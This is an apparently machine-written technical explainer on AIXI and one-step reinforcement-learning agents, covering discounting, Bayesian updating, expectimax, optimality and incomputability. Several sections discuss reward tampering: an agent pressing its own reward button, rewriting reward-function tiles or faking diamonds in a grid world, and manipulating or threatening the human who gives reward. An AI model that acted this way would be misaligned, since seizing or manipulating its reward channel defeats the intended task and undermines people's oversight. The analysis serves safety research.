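# AIXI and its one-step variants: how they choose actions and when they manipulate their reward

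## The interaction between an agent, its environment and its reward

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. A reinforcement-learning agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI doesn't know in advance what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program could express and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI serves as a theoretical limit. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe it as a useful model of powerful goal-driven AI.

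A one-step agent has the same beliefs as AIXI but counts only the reward of the current step. The two agents therefore agree on what each action would lead to, but they can disagree on which action to take, including whether to interfere with the source of their reward. Taking control of that source may take time and bring no reward in the meantime. An agent that counts all future reward may still find this worthwhile, while a one-step agent has no reason to act for reward that comes later. If the interference brings reward within a single step, though, this difference may disappear. Exact definitions are needed to determine how far a short horizon removes the reason to interfere.

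### The loop

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a series of numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment responds with a percept. A percept consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far.

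The reward can be sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a chess example in which the agent receives +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. An agent that counts only the next reward would value two moves equally unless one of them might end the game at once.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the possible percepts for every history and next action. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities that these two rules give to its actions and percepts, turn by turn. Both rules may depend on everything that has happened so far. This makes the theory more general than most textbook reinforcement learning, which assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

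The environment here is everything outside the agent's policy, including the room, the people in it, and any hardware that computes the reward and sends it to the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it models itself as acting on the world from outside, with a policy that nothing in the world can overwrite. In a physical machine, the policy can be overwritten. The hardware that computes the reward is part of the environment both in theory and in practice, so the agent's actions can affect it.

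### Adding up reward

Suppose a warehouse robot has three steps left and a nearly empty battery. If it delivers a parcel now, it earns a reward of 1, but the battery dies and it earns nothing in the last two steps. If it recharges now, it earns 0 and then delivers a parcel in each of the last two steps, earning 1 each time.

To compare the two sequences, the agent needs a rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual rule multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1, for each further step of delay. The discounted return from step *t* onwards is

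$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

For the robot this gives:

| Discount factor γ | Deliver now (1, 0, 0) | Recharge first (0, 1, 1) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | Recharge |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | Deliver |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Deliver |

The preference flips at a γ of about 0.62. The facts about batteries and parcels are the same in every row. (Many papers multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the return between 0 and 1 when the rewards themselves lie in that range. At γ = 0.9 the two returns become 0.1 and 0.171. Their order doesn't change, and the figures here leave the factor out.)

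The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards an agent counts. One way to impose a horizon is to add up the first *H* rewards and ignore the rest. Setting either *H* to 1 or the discount factor γ to 0 leaves only the current reward, which produces the one-step agent. At the other extreme, the agent in Hutter's 2003 formulation has a fixed lifetime and sums all its rewards until the end of it, without discounting.

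A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives every future reward some weight, but distant rewards have little effect on the return. Kim and Lee measure this with an "effective horizon", the smallest number of steps after which all the remaining reward together cannot change the scaled return by more than a chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.01, the effective horizon is 7 steps when γ is 0.5, 44 when γ is 0.9 and 459 when γ is 0.99. Small changes in γ near 1 therefore greatly change how far ahead a reward can noticeably influence a choice.

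An agent's intelligence doesn't determine which γ it should use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that for tasks without a fixed end, the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique optimal solution, so somebody has to choose a discounting scheme. An agent is called myopic if its objective gives no weight to reward beyond a short, fixed horizon, though it may still know what will happen after that horizon.

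So far the robot knew what would follow each action, but an agent can normally only work with expected returns. The value of a policy, given a history, is the discounted return the agent can expect if it follows that policy from then on. The action-value, written Q, is the discounted return it can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows a given policy afterwards.

Suppose the robot believes the charger has an 80% chance of working, and a failed charge leaves it stranded with no further reward. With γ = 0.9, the action-value of recharging is 0.8 × 1.71 = 1.368, which is still greater than 1. An action-value depends on the policy followed after the action as well as on the action itself. The figure of 1.368 assumes that the robot delivers parcels once it has power. If its policy were to sit idle beside the charger, the action-value of recharging would be 0.

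The two quantities are tied together by the Bellman equations. Without the scaling factor, the one that matters most here reads

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma V(h')\,\right],$$

where *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action, *V* is the value of the policy, and *h′* is the history one step later. In words: take the reward that comes now, add the discounted value of wherever the action leads, and average over what might happen. When the charger works, the robot's value one step later is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and 0.9 × 1.9 gives back the 1.71 in the table. An agent can thus compress an entire future into one number per action, provided it has some way of getting *V*.

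### Predicting from several hypotheses

An agent that knew its true environment could calculate the best policy for it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the agent generally does not know its environment, and that the hard part is learning about it while trying to collect reward.

The Bayesian answer is to keep a list of candidate environments, give each one a weight equal to its current probability, and predict with the weighted average. That average is the mixture environment, written ξ (the Greek letter xi):

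$$\xi(e \mid h,a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(e \mid h,a)$$

Here *e* is a possible next percept, ν runs over the hypotheses, and *w* is the weight of each hypothesis after history *h*. When a percept arrives, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it.

For example, suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0.8 on "the charger is sound" and 0.2 on "the charger is faulty". Before it has to choose, it checks a warning light, which shows red 10% of the time on a sound charger and 40% of the time on a faulty one. The mixture's probability of red is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the light shows red, the weight of "sound" falls to 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.16 = 0.5, and the weight of "faulty" rises to 0.5.

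After that update, the robot should deliver the parcel straight away instead of recharging. The action-value of recharging falls from 1.368 to 0.5 × 1.71 = 0.855, which is below the 1 it would get by delivering. A one-step agent would arrive at the same 50:50 belief but would deliver the parcel both before and after the update, because its beliefs about the charger have no bearing on the current reward.

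The mixture ξ is itself an environment, since it gives probabilities of percepts for every history and action. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) uses one definition for both the true, unknown environment and the agent's model of it. The agent can therefore calculate values and action-values in ξ as though it were the real world. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, and its starting weights come from a "universal prior" that favours short programs.

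*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a classic theorem that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1 if the process that actually generates the percepts is among the hypotheses and has positive weight. This condition is called the "grain of truth". The guarantee covers only the course of action the agent actually follows, not what would have happened after actions it never takes. For example, a robot that never plugs itself in may stay wrong about the charger forever.

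### Where the reward comes from

Reward is a number inside the percept, and each hypothesis predicts that number in the same way as it predicts the camera image. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* introduces reward as a signal of how good the agent's current situation is. It expressly leaves open what makes the reward high or low, so that one framework can cover chess, driving and anything else for which somebody can supply a score. In 2003, Hutter pictured humans as the eventual environment, using the reward to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

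The formulas do not represent that intention. Suppose a supervisor presses a button whenever a parcel arrives, and each press sends the robot a reward of 1. If the robot presses the button itself, it also receives a reward of 1. The observations in the two histories will probably differ, but either press adds the same amount to the return.

Learning doesn't necessarily show the agent what its reward depends on. The hypotheses "reward follows delivered parcels" and "reward follows presses of the button" give the same probability to every percept as long as every delivery leads to a press and nothing else does. Updating then leaves the ratio of their weights at its prior value. This is an extreme case of what Genewein and colleagues describe, a reward signal that gives only partial information about the task.

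The reward channel is the physical or institutional process that produces the reward signal and delivers it to the agent. The term appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In the robot's case, the channel includes the supervisor's eyes, the button and the cable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls much the same thing the reward process. It separates the observed reward, the number that reaches the agent, from the intended reward, the number that would encourage the task the designers had in mind. Reward tampering means gaining reward by influencing the reward channel instead of doing the intended task.

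Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate two ways an agent can manipulate its reward. The agent pushes objects around and should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, certain tiles hold the settings of the reward function, and stepping on a tile flips its setting between −1 and +1. The best plan for a standard reinforcement-learning agent is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and then collect both. In the other version, the reward function stays the same, but the agent can corrupt the function's input. The agent covers its own field of view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

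Everitt and colleagues exclude exploiting a badly written reward function, which they call "gaming", from reward tampering. If the robot earns a reward for every parcel that enters the loading bay and carries one parcel in and out all day, the reward channel is still working as its builders made it. However, they also class the fake diamonds as a special variety of gaming, so the boundary between gaming and tampering isn't entirely sharp.

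The definition has a deeper difficulty, which they acknowledge for the first of their two forms. The mathematical description of an environment is not enough to tell whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Somebody must first label part of the environment as "the reward function" and state the conditions under which it should match the intended task. AIXI's hypotheses contain no such labels, only rules that turn histories and actions into percepts. "Tampering" is therefore a judgement that people make about the agent's behaviour from outside, and no term in the agent's own calculation corresponds to it.

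Manipulation includes reward tampering, but also covers influencing the person who gives the reward by means other than doing the task. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social-media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If that is true, and the intended task was to serve useful content, the algorithms are already acting on their reward channel, which includes the users.

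Hutter raised both possibilities in 2012, when he asked what a humanoid robot with an "AIXI brain" would do if people let it loose in society. He asked whether it would manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward, and whether it would hack its reward system. He compared hacking the reward system to taking drugs and judged it unlikely, because the agent would die and its long-term reward would be small. This was a quick guess in a list of largely unexplored problems, and the reasoning works only if the agent counts long-term reward. A long horizon can give an agent a reason to try to control its reward, but also a reason to avoid any method that would destroy the agent.

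### Two meanings of "one-step"

The phrase "one-step" can describe what an agent counts or how far it searches, and the two are easy to run together.

The one-step agent considers only the next reward. It delivers the parcel instead of going to the charger because delivery gives the larger immediate reward.

A one-step planner compares only the actions available now, but it scores each one by all the reward it expects to follow, given how it expects to behave later. If it expects to deliver parcels once it has power, it scores recharging at 1.71 and delivering at 1, so it goes to the charger. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions, works this way.

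Only the one-step agent is myopic. The one-step planner searches only one action ahead, but a reward a hundred steps away can still determine which action it chooses, and so can the prospect of controlling that reward.

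## How AIXI chooses an action

For each action it could take now, AIXI considers every percept that might follow, the best action it could take after each percept, and so on up to its horizon, the last step that counts. It scores each possible current action by the expected total reward of the resulting branching plan, then takes the action with the highest score.

In 2003, Hutter derived this rule from ordinary decision theory for an agent that knows the probability of each response from its environment. AIXI replaces those known probabilities with the mixture environment ξ.

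### Reading the equation from the inside out

In his 2012 overview, Hutter writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. At step *k*, with a fixed last step *m*, the agent takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *e* and *r* are actions, percepts and rewards, and the subscript 1:*m* means "from step 1 to step *m*". *q* is a program, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The "arg max" picks the action that maximises the expression after it. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

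The sum on the right runs over programs, each a candidate environment that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The condition under the sum includes only programs that, given the actions the agent actually took, reproduce every percept so far and then produce the particular future under consideration. A program that gets one past percept wrong is permanently excluded, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. Using only deterministic programs loses no generality, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

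Each surviving program contributes a weight of 2 to the minus its length. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and every extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior. It has a simple interpretation: if someone fed the machine coin flips instead of a written program, the chance that the first ten flips would spell out one particular 10-bit program is 1/1024. Adding up the weights therefore gives the probability that ξ assigns to a possible future, up to a constant factor. (The equation leaves out the division that completes a Bayesian update, because the divisor is the same for every action and doesn't affect the choice.)

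The square bracket contains the undiscounted total reward from now until step *m*. To its left, averages over percepts alternate with maxima over actions. The agent starts at the last step. For every history that could lead there, it averages the total reward over the possible final percepts for each final action, and keeps the action with the highest average. That average becomes the history's value. The agent then uses these values to do the same one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

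This procedure is called expectimax. It resembles the minimax search of a chess program, but it averages over what the environment might do instead of assuming an opponent's best reply. The search tree grows quickly with the length of the plan. With only two actions and two possible percepts per step, a ten-step plan has 4¹⁰ branches, or about a million.

### When trying something new is worth it

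Suppose that only two programs, A and B, are consistent with the history, and the agent has two actions, "safe" and "try". Safe always gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. Try always gives a reward of 0 under A and 1 under B. A is two bits shorter than B, so it has four times the weight. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

With one step left, safe is worth 0.5 and try is worth 0.2, so the agent plays safe.

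With five steps left, however, AIXI tries first. There is an 80% chance that it receives 0, which eliminates B, and the best it can then do is play safe four times, for a total of 2. There is a 20% chance that it receives 1, which eliminates A, and the best it can then do is keep trying, for a total of 5. The expected total from trying first is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, while playing safe throughout gives 2.5.

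With *m* steps left, trying first is worth

$$0.2m + 0.4(m-1).$$

The first term covers the 20% chance of earning 1 at every step, and the second covers the 80% chance of earning nothing once and 0.5 at each remaining step. Playing safe throughout is worth 0.5*m*, which equals the sum of these terms at *m* = 4.

| Steps left | Try first | Safe first, then the best continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
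| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

In the last row, the right-hand figure is 5.5 rather than 5 because the agent could play safe now and try at the next step. The agent learns nothing by waiting, though, because safe gives the same reward under both hypotheses. With five or more steps left, each step of delay lowers its expected total reward by 0.1.

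The equation has no term that rewards curiosity, so AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with methods that give an agent extra reward for novelty. Trying lowers expected reward by 0.3 at the first step, and AIXI makes up that loss only because the result can change what it does later. If try gave a reward of 0.4 under B instead of 1, a single attempt would still reveal which hypothesis was true, but AIXI would never make it, because safe would be the better action under both hypotheses.

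### Why AIXI doesn't predict its own later actions

The agent can reach 2.6 because AIXI's equation takes each later maximum after the earlier percepts, so the agent can plan to continue if the first try yields reward and to stop if it doesn't. If it had to commit to all five actions in advance, trying once and then playing safe would bring 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2, and trying five times would bring 1. No fixed sequence that includes a try beats 2.5.

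AIXI also assigns no probabilities to its later actions. Hutter's notation assigns probabilities only to percepts, conditional on the agent's actions. The agent averages over percepts because the environment determines them, and maximises over actions because it will choose them itself.

The difference matters even in this small example. Suppose an agent expected to choose its last four actions by flipping a coin, whatever it had learned by then. Trying first would be worth 0.2 × (1 + 4 × 0.75) + 0.8 × (0 + 4 × 0.25) = 1.6, and playing safe first would be worth 0.5 + 4 × 0.35 = 1.9. This agent would play safe, because what it learned from trying would not affect its later actions.

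With a fixed last step, AIXI can rely on its later choices because the later agent maximises the same sum of rewards. Hutter also allows the horizon to move forward with the agent, so that it always counts the next *h* rewards. Today's plan then wrongly assumes that tomorrow's agent will stop counting at the same step as today's. Tomorrow's agent will count one step further and may abandon the plan. Maximising over later actions also assumes that nothing in the world will overwrite the policy before those steps arrive, which is the dualism described in the previous section.

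### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own mixture ξ. This property is called Bayes-optimality, and Genewein and colleagues take it to be the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. The expectation is an average over the environments in ξ, so another policy can do better in a particular environment. In the five-step example, if A is true, AIXI gets 2 while an agent that always plays safe gets 2.5. AIXI risks this loss because it gets a total of 5 if B is true.

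In 2003, Hutter hoped for a stronger guarantee, that a policy could be self-optimising. A policy is self-optimising if its average reward per step approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. He showed with a two-world example that no policy can do this in every environment. In one world, the first action "0" leads to heaven (a reward of 1 forever) and "1" leads to hell (a reward of 0 forever). In the other world, the two are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two worlds, where an agent that knew the environment would have reached heaven.

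Hutter showed that if some policy is self-optimising across a class of environments, then so is a Bayesian agent like AIXI whose mixture covers just that class. Such a policy exists for repeated games, prediction problems and bandits (slot machines with unknown odds). One also exists for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. AIXI uses the class of all computable environments, which includes the heaven and hell environments, so no policy is self-optimising across it.

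Hutter also showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. For any policy and any rival, there is a history after which they act differently. Some computable environment leads to that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival therefore does worse than the policy in that environment.

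### How a bad prior can fix AIXI's behaviour

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the universal prior depends on the choice of machine *U*. This choice matters little in pure prediction. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

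A dogmatic prior is built around any computable policy, called the dogma. It puts weight 1/2 on an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the dogma, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. It puts weight ε/2 on the ordinary mixture itself, where ε is a small number. This prior still gives every computable environment some positive weight, so it counts as a universal prior.

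An agent that follows the dogma never sees evidence against the threat, because the two parts of the prior predict the same percepts until it deviates. Their relative weights therefore don't change. With ε = 0.01, the threat keeps about 99% of the weight, and the expected value of any deviation is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI follows the dogma as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the dogma is "always play safe", which gives a steady reward of 0.5, the agent never deviates, even with a million steps left and even if deviating would give a reward of 1 every time.

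The rigged machine doesn't have to be especially unusual to produce this. Leike and Hutter calculate that for ε = 0.01, it needs 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. A constant that seems negligible in the theory of prediction can therefore determine all of an agent's actions.

A stronger result holds for an agent with a finite lifetime. For any policy, some universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one for as long as the agent keeps following it. A claim about what AIXI would do, including whether it would seize control of its reward, therefore depends on an assumption about the prior. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence for this reason. They suggest ruling out machines like theirs as unnatural, but point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

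A short horizon can weaken a dogma. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy the dogma prescribes gets every third bit right. An agent with a long horizon keeps following that policy, because an average reward of 1/3 is far above the threshold. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a constant horizon of 1 succeeds at sequence prediction, because it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". When it expects the policy's next prediction to be wrong, it has almost nothing to lose by deviating.

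### How much exploration is enough

Even with a reasonable prior, AIXI's exploration has limits, and the safe/try example can show where they come from. If hypothesis B has weight *w* instead of 0.2, the same calculation gives a tie at

$$m = \frac{1}{w} - 1.$$

If the weight is 0.01, trying is worthwhile only when more than 99 steps remain. If B's program is 20 bits longer than A's, B's weight is about one in a million, so the agent needs about a million remaining steps.

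A discounting agent has no last step, but trying is still worthwhile for it only if *w* is greater than (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is about 0.09 when γ is 0.9. An agent with that discount factor never tests a version of B with a weight of 0.05, because playing safe leaves the weight unchanged. Leike and Hutter explain the general problem similarly, saying that a discounting Bayesian agent has to start exploiting what it knows so early that it keeps the biases of its prior.

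Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, report that Laurent Orseau had refuted this a year earlier by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They then ask whether any other agent could do better, by either of two standards. The value of a strongly asymptotically optimal policy converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class. The value of a weakly asymptotically optimal policy has to converge only on average over time, so the policy can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

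They proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, given a computable discount function. The proof uses two environments. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a policy that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The second is the same, except that after this point a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never makes such a run, so it never learns which environment it is in. In the second environment, its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible value forever.

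For some discount functions, including the usual one with a constant γ, some policies meet the weak standard, but no computer can run them. For some others, whose effective horizon keeps growing as the agent ages, no policy meets it.

An agent that isn't restricted to deterministic policies can have a value that approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, provided that its horizon is bounded. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves this for an agent that explores at random, with a higher probability the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. AIXI has no explicit exploration rule.

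Neither kind of asymptotic optimality is clearly desirable. Lattimore and Hutter concede that an agent that has fallen into a hell it can't escape counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp, an agent that meets the weak standard, has to take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. AIXI's reluctance to explore seems less of a defect by comparison.

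### Why no computer can run AIXI

The sum over programs is infinite, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is incomputable no matter which universal machine defines its prior.

No program can compute AIXI's actions, and the proof is by contradiction. If a program could, another program could run it and use it to build a hostile environment. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after the first departure. AIXI would learn to predict, correctly, that its own behaviour gets no reward. But the hostile environment is computable, so it has positive weight in the prior. It also predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below that starting value, and neither does the expected reward for departing.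 Eventually AIXI would expect more reward from departing than from continuing, so it would have to choose an action other than the one it chooses, which is impossible.

Incomputability comes in degrees. A quantity is limit-computable if some algorithm produces guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise ordinary computation can't approximate it and it is useless as a guide to practical research. They find two reasons why AIXI is not limit-computable by default, although Hutter had described it that way in 2012.

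One problem is ties between actions. At four steps, try and safe are both worth exactly 2. An algorithm that estimates the two values ever more precisely will never establish that they are equal, because a tiny difference might still turn up later. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

The other reason concerns environments that can end. Some programs stop producing percepts, which one might interpret as the agent's death. The traditional definition of AIXI's value with an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, followed by rewards of 0 forever. Under the traditional definition, the first action has a value of 0, so the agent prefers the second. If the definition counts every reward the agent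 receives, the agent prefers the first, and the value is also easier to compute. With both repairs, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

### Approximations and AIXI's standing today

Hutter proposed a computable substitute, AIXI*tl*, together with the original theory. By a formal measure he defines, it does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per action. Its own computation time is on the order of *t* × 2ˡ, which for programs of 100 bits is about 10³⁰ times *t*.

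The best-known practical approximation of AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, the subject of *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*. It replaces the sum over all programs with context-tree weighting, a Bayesian data-compression method that predicts the next symbol from the most recent ones. It also randomly samples promising branches instead of searching the full expectimax tree, using a search method that had recently succeeded at Go. Hutter reported in 2012 that a single such agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. He thought such results were finally silencing the criticism that the approach was only a theory.

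That was premature. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, write that researchers still lack practical algorithms that scale, and that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but provides no method for building one. They still treat AIXI as the best-understood upper limit of machine intelligence, though they acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may cause problems in practice as well as in theory.

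They also tentatively connect AIXI to current systems. Training a large model to predict text can be seen as a crude, resource-limited approximation of AIXI's universal predictor. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit planning to the model. They say the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive, and how closely today's AI agents match AIXI's planning is an open question.

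AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains an exact copy of AIXI. It therefore can't represent another AIXI agent as part of its environment, or itself as a machine inside the world. Genewein and colleagues point to a recent extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues that addresses both problems.

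## How the one-step agent chooses an action

The one-step agent takes the action with the highest expected reward in the current step. Its rule follows from AIXI's equation if the last step that counts, *m*, is the current step *k*. The later averages and maxima then disappear, which leaves

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e} r(e)\,\xi(e\mid h,a),$$

where *r*(*e*) is the reward in percept *e*. For each action, the agent multiplies the reward in every possible percept by the probability that ξ gives to that percept, and adds up the results. The Bellman equation leads to the same rule. With γ = 0, the term for everything after the current step drops out, so an action's Q is simply its expected immediate reward. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the agent takes the action most likely to bring a 1.

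The agent has the same beliefs as AIXI and updates them the same way. Suppose a robot can take a parcel to the front door or the back door and gets a reward of 1 if somebody accepts it. The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the day shift being on duty and 0.3 to the night shift. The day shift accepts 60% of parcels at the front and 30% at the back, and the night shift accepts 20% at the front and 80% at the back. The expected reward is 0.48 at the front and 0.45 at the back, so the robot goes to the front. If it first sees something twice as likely under the night shift as under the day shift, the probability of the night shift rises to 0.46. The expected rewards become 0.42 at the front and 0.53 at the back, so the robot goes to the back.

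The designers decide what counts as a single step. A step of chess includes the opponent's reply, and a step in some other task might last a millisecond or a day. The length matters for manipulation because a longer step leaves more time for a scheme to increase the agent's reward.

Hutter considers this rule but doesn't name the agent, saying only that it acts "greedily". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, similarly refer to a "very shortsighted agent". They don't use the descriptive labels "one-step agent" and "one-step AIXI".

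### What the agent gives up

Hutter warns that an agent with a horizon of one would play chess very badly, even if its reward reflected the number of pieces on the board instead of just the final result. It would avoid a capture that lost its queen to the opponent's next reply, but it would take a pawn if that lost the queen one move later.

Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to illustrate the same weakness. At the bottom of the slide, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle *k* gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, while climbing gives 0. In the cycle after a climb, the agent slides down regardless of which action it chooses, and sliding in cycle *k* gives 2⁻ᵏ. The rewards halve with each cycle because Legg and Hutter require the total reward in every environment to be at most 1, which lets them avoid using a discount factor.

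| Policy | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Total over all cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Climb, then slide, and repeat | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

One very simple learning agent tested in this environment keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest estimated next reward 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. A second agent works the same way but bases its estimates on the last two steps. Both stay at the bottom except when a random action sends them up. Past trips down the slide don't change this, because the reward for sliding comes one cycle too late to count in favour of climbing.

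A third agent adds its estimates of the next two rewards. In cycle 1, resting twice would bring 3/64 (about 0.05), while climbing and then sliding would bring 0.25, so it climbs.

The one-step agent predicts far better than any of these tables, but even if it is certain that a reward of 1/4 is available in cycle 2, it prefers 1/32 now. Giving the future a little weight would change its behaviour. If a discount factor γ applies on top of the shrinking rewards, climbing is the better policy whenever γ is greater than 2/15, or about 0.13.

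The one-step agent also never gives up immediate reward to gain information. In the safe/try example, it plays safe however many steps remain. Hutter gives another example, for problems where the only way to learn how good an option is is to try it, such as finding a painting that a particular person likes. The agent chooses repeatedly between two options and tries to keep its costs low. Each option has a fixed cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. Both have an expected cost of 2.5 at first, so the agent's first choice is arbitrary. If that option turns out to cost 2, the agent repeats it forever, because it still expects the other to cost 2.5.

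An agent that counts its next *m* choices can do better. Trying the other option costs 2.5 on average. There is a one in four chance that it costs only 1, and otherwise the agent can settle for 2, so each later choice costs 1.75 on average. The expected total is

$$2.5+1.75(m-1),$$

compared with 2*m* for repeating the first option. The two are equal when *m* is 3. With four choices left, trying the other option has an expected total cost of 7.75, against 8 for staying put.

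The one-step agent sometimes tries an unfamiliar option. If the first option gives a loss of 3, the agent switches immediately because it expects a loss of 2.5 from the unfamiliar one. It may learn something useful, but it switches only because it expects a lower loss in the current step.

### When the next reward is enough

If every action has the same discounted future value, only the immediate reward can affect the choice, and a long horizon makes no difference. This is true when the action affects neither what happens later nor what the agent learns.

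Legg and Hutter describe a game in which looking one round ahead is enough. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will result from tossing two 50-cent coins and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, the best guess is two heads, which is right 64% of the time. The player may have to learn about the bias from experience, but it sees how the coins land whatever it guesses. It should therefore always make the guess most likely to be right, even with a thousand rounds left.

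This would no longer hold if the player couldn't see the coins and learned only whether the guess was right. After a wrong guess of one head, the player wouldn't know whether there were no heads or two. A different guess might reveal more about the bias, so a player with many rounds left could have a reason to make it even if it were less likely to win that round.

Bandit problems fail the test for the same reason. Pulling one slot machine's arm doesn't change how any machine pays out later, but it reveals only that machine's payoff. The two options with unknown costs form a simple bandit problem. If the agent saw both costs after its first choice, it would choose the cheaper option from then on without having to try both, and a horizon of one would be enough.

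Hutter's main example of a task that needs no look-ahead is sequence prediction, in which the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The agent can infer the bit from the reward, since a wrong guess of 0 means the bit was 1, so either guess gives it the same information. Hutter shows that an agent makes the same predictions whatever its horizon if it knows the probabilities governing the sequence.

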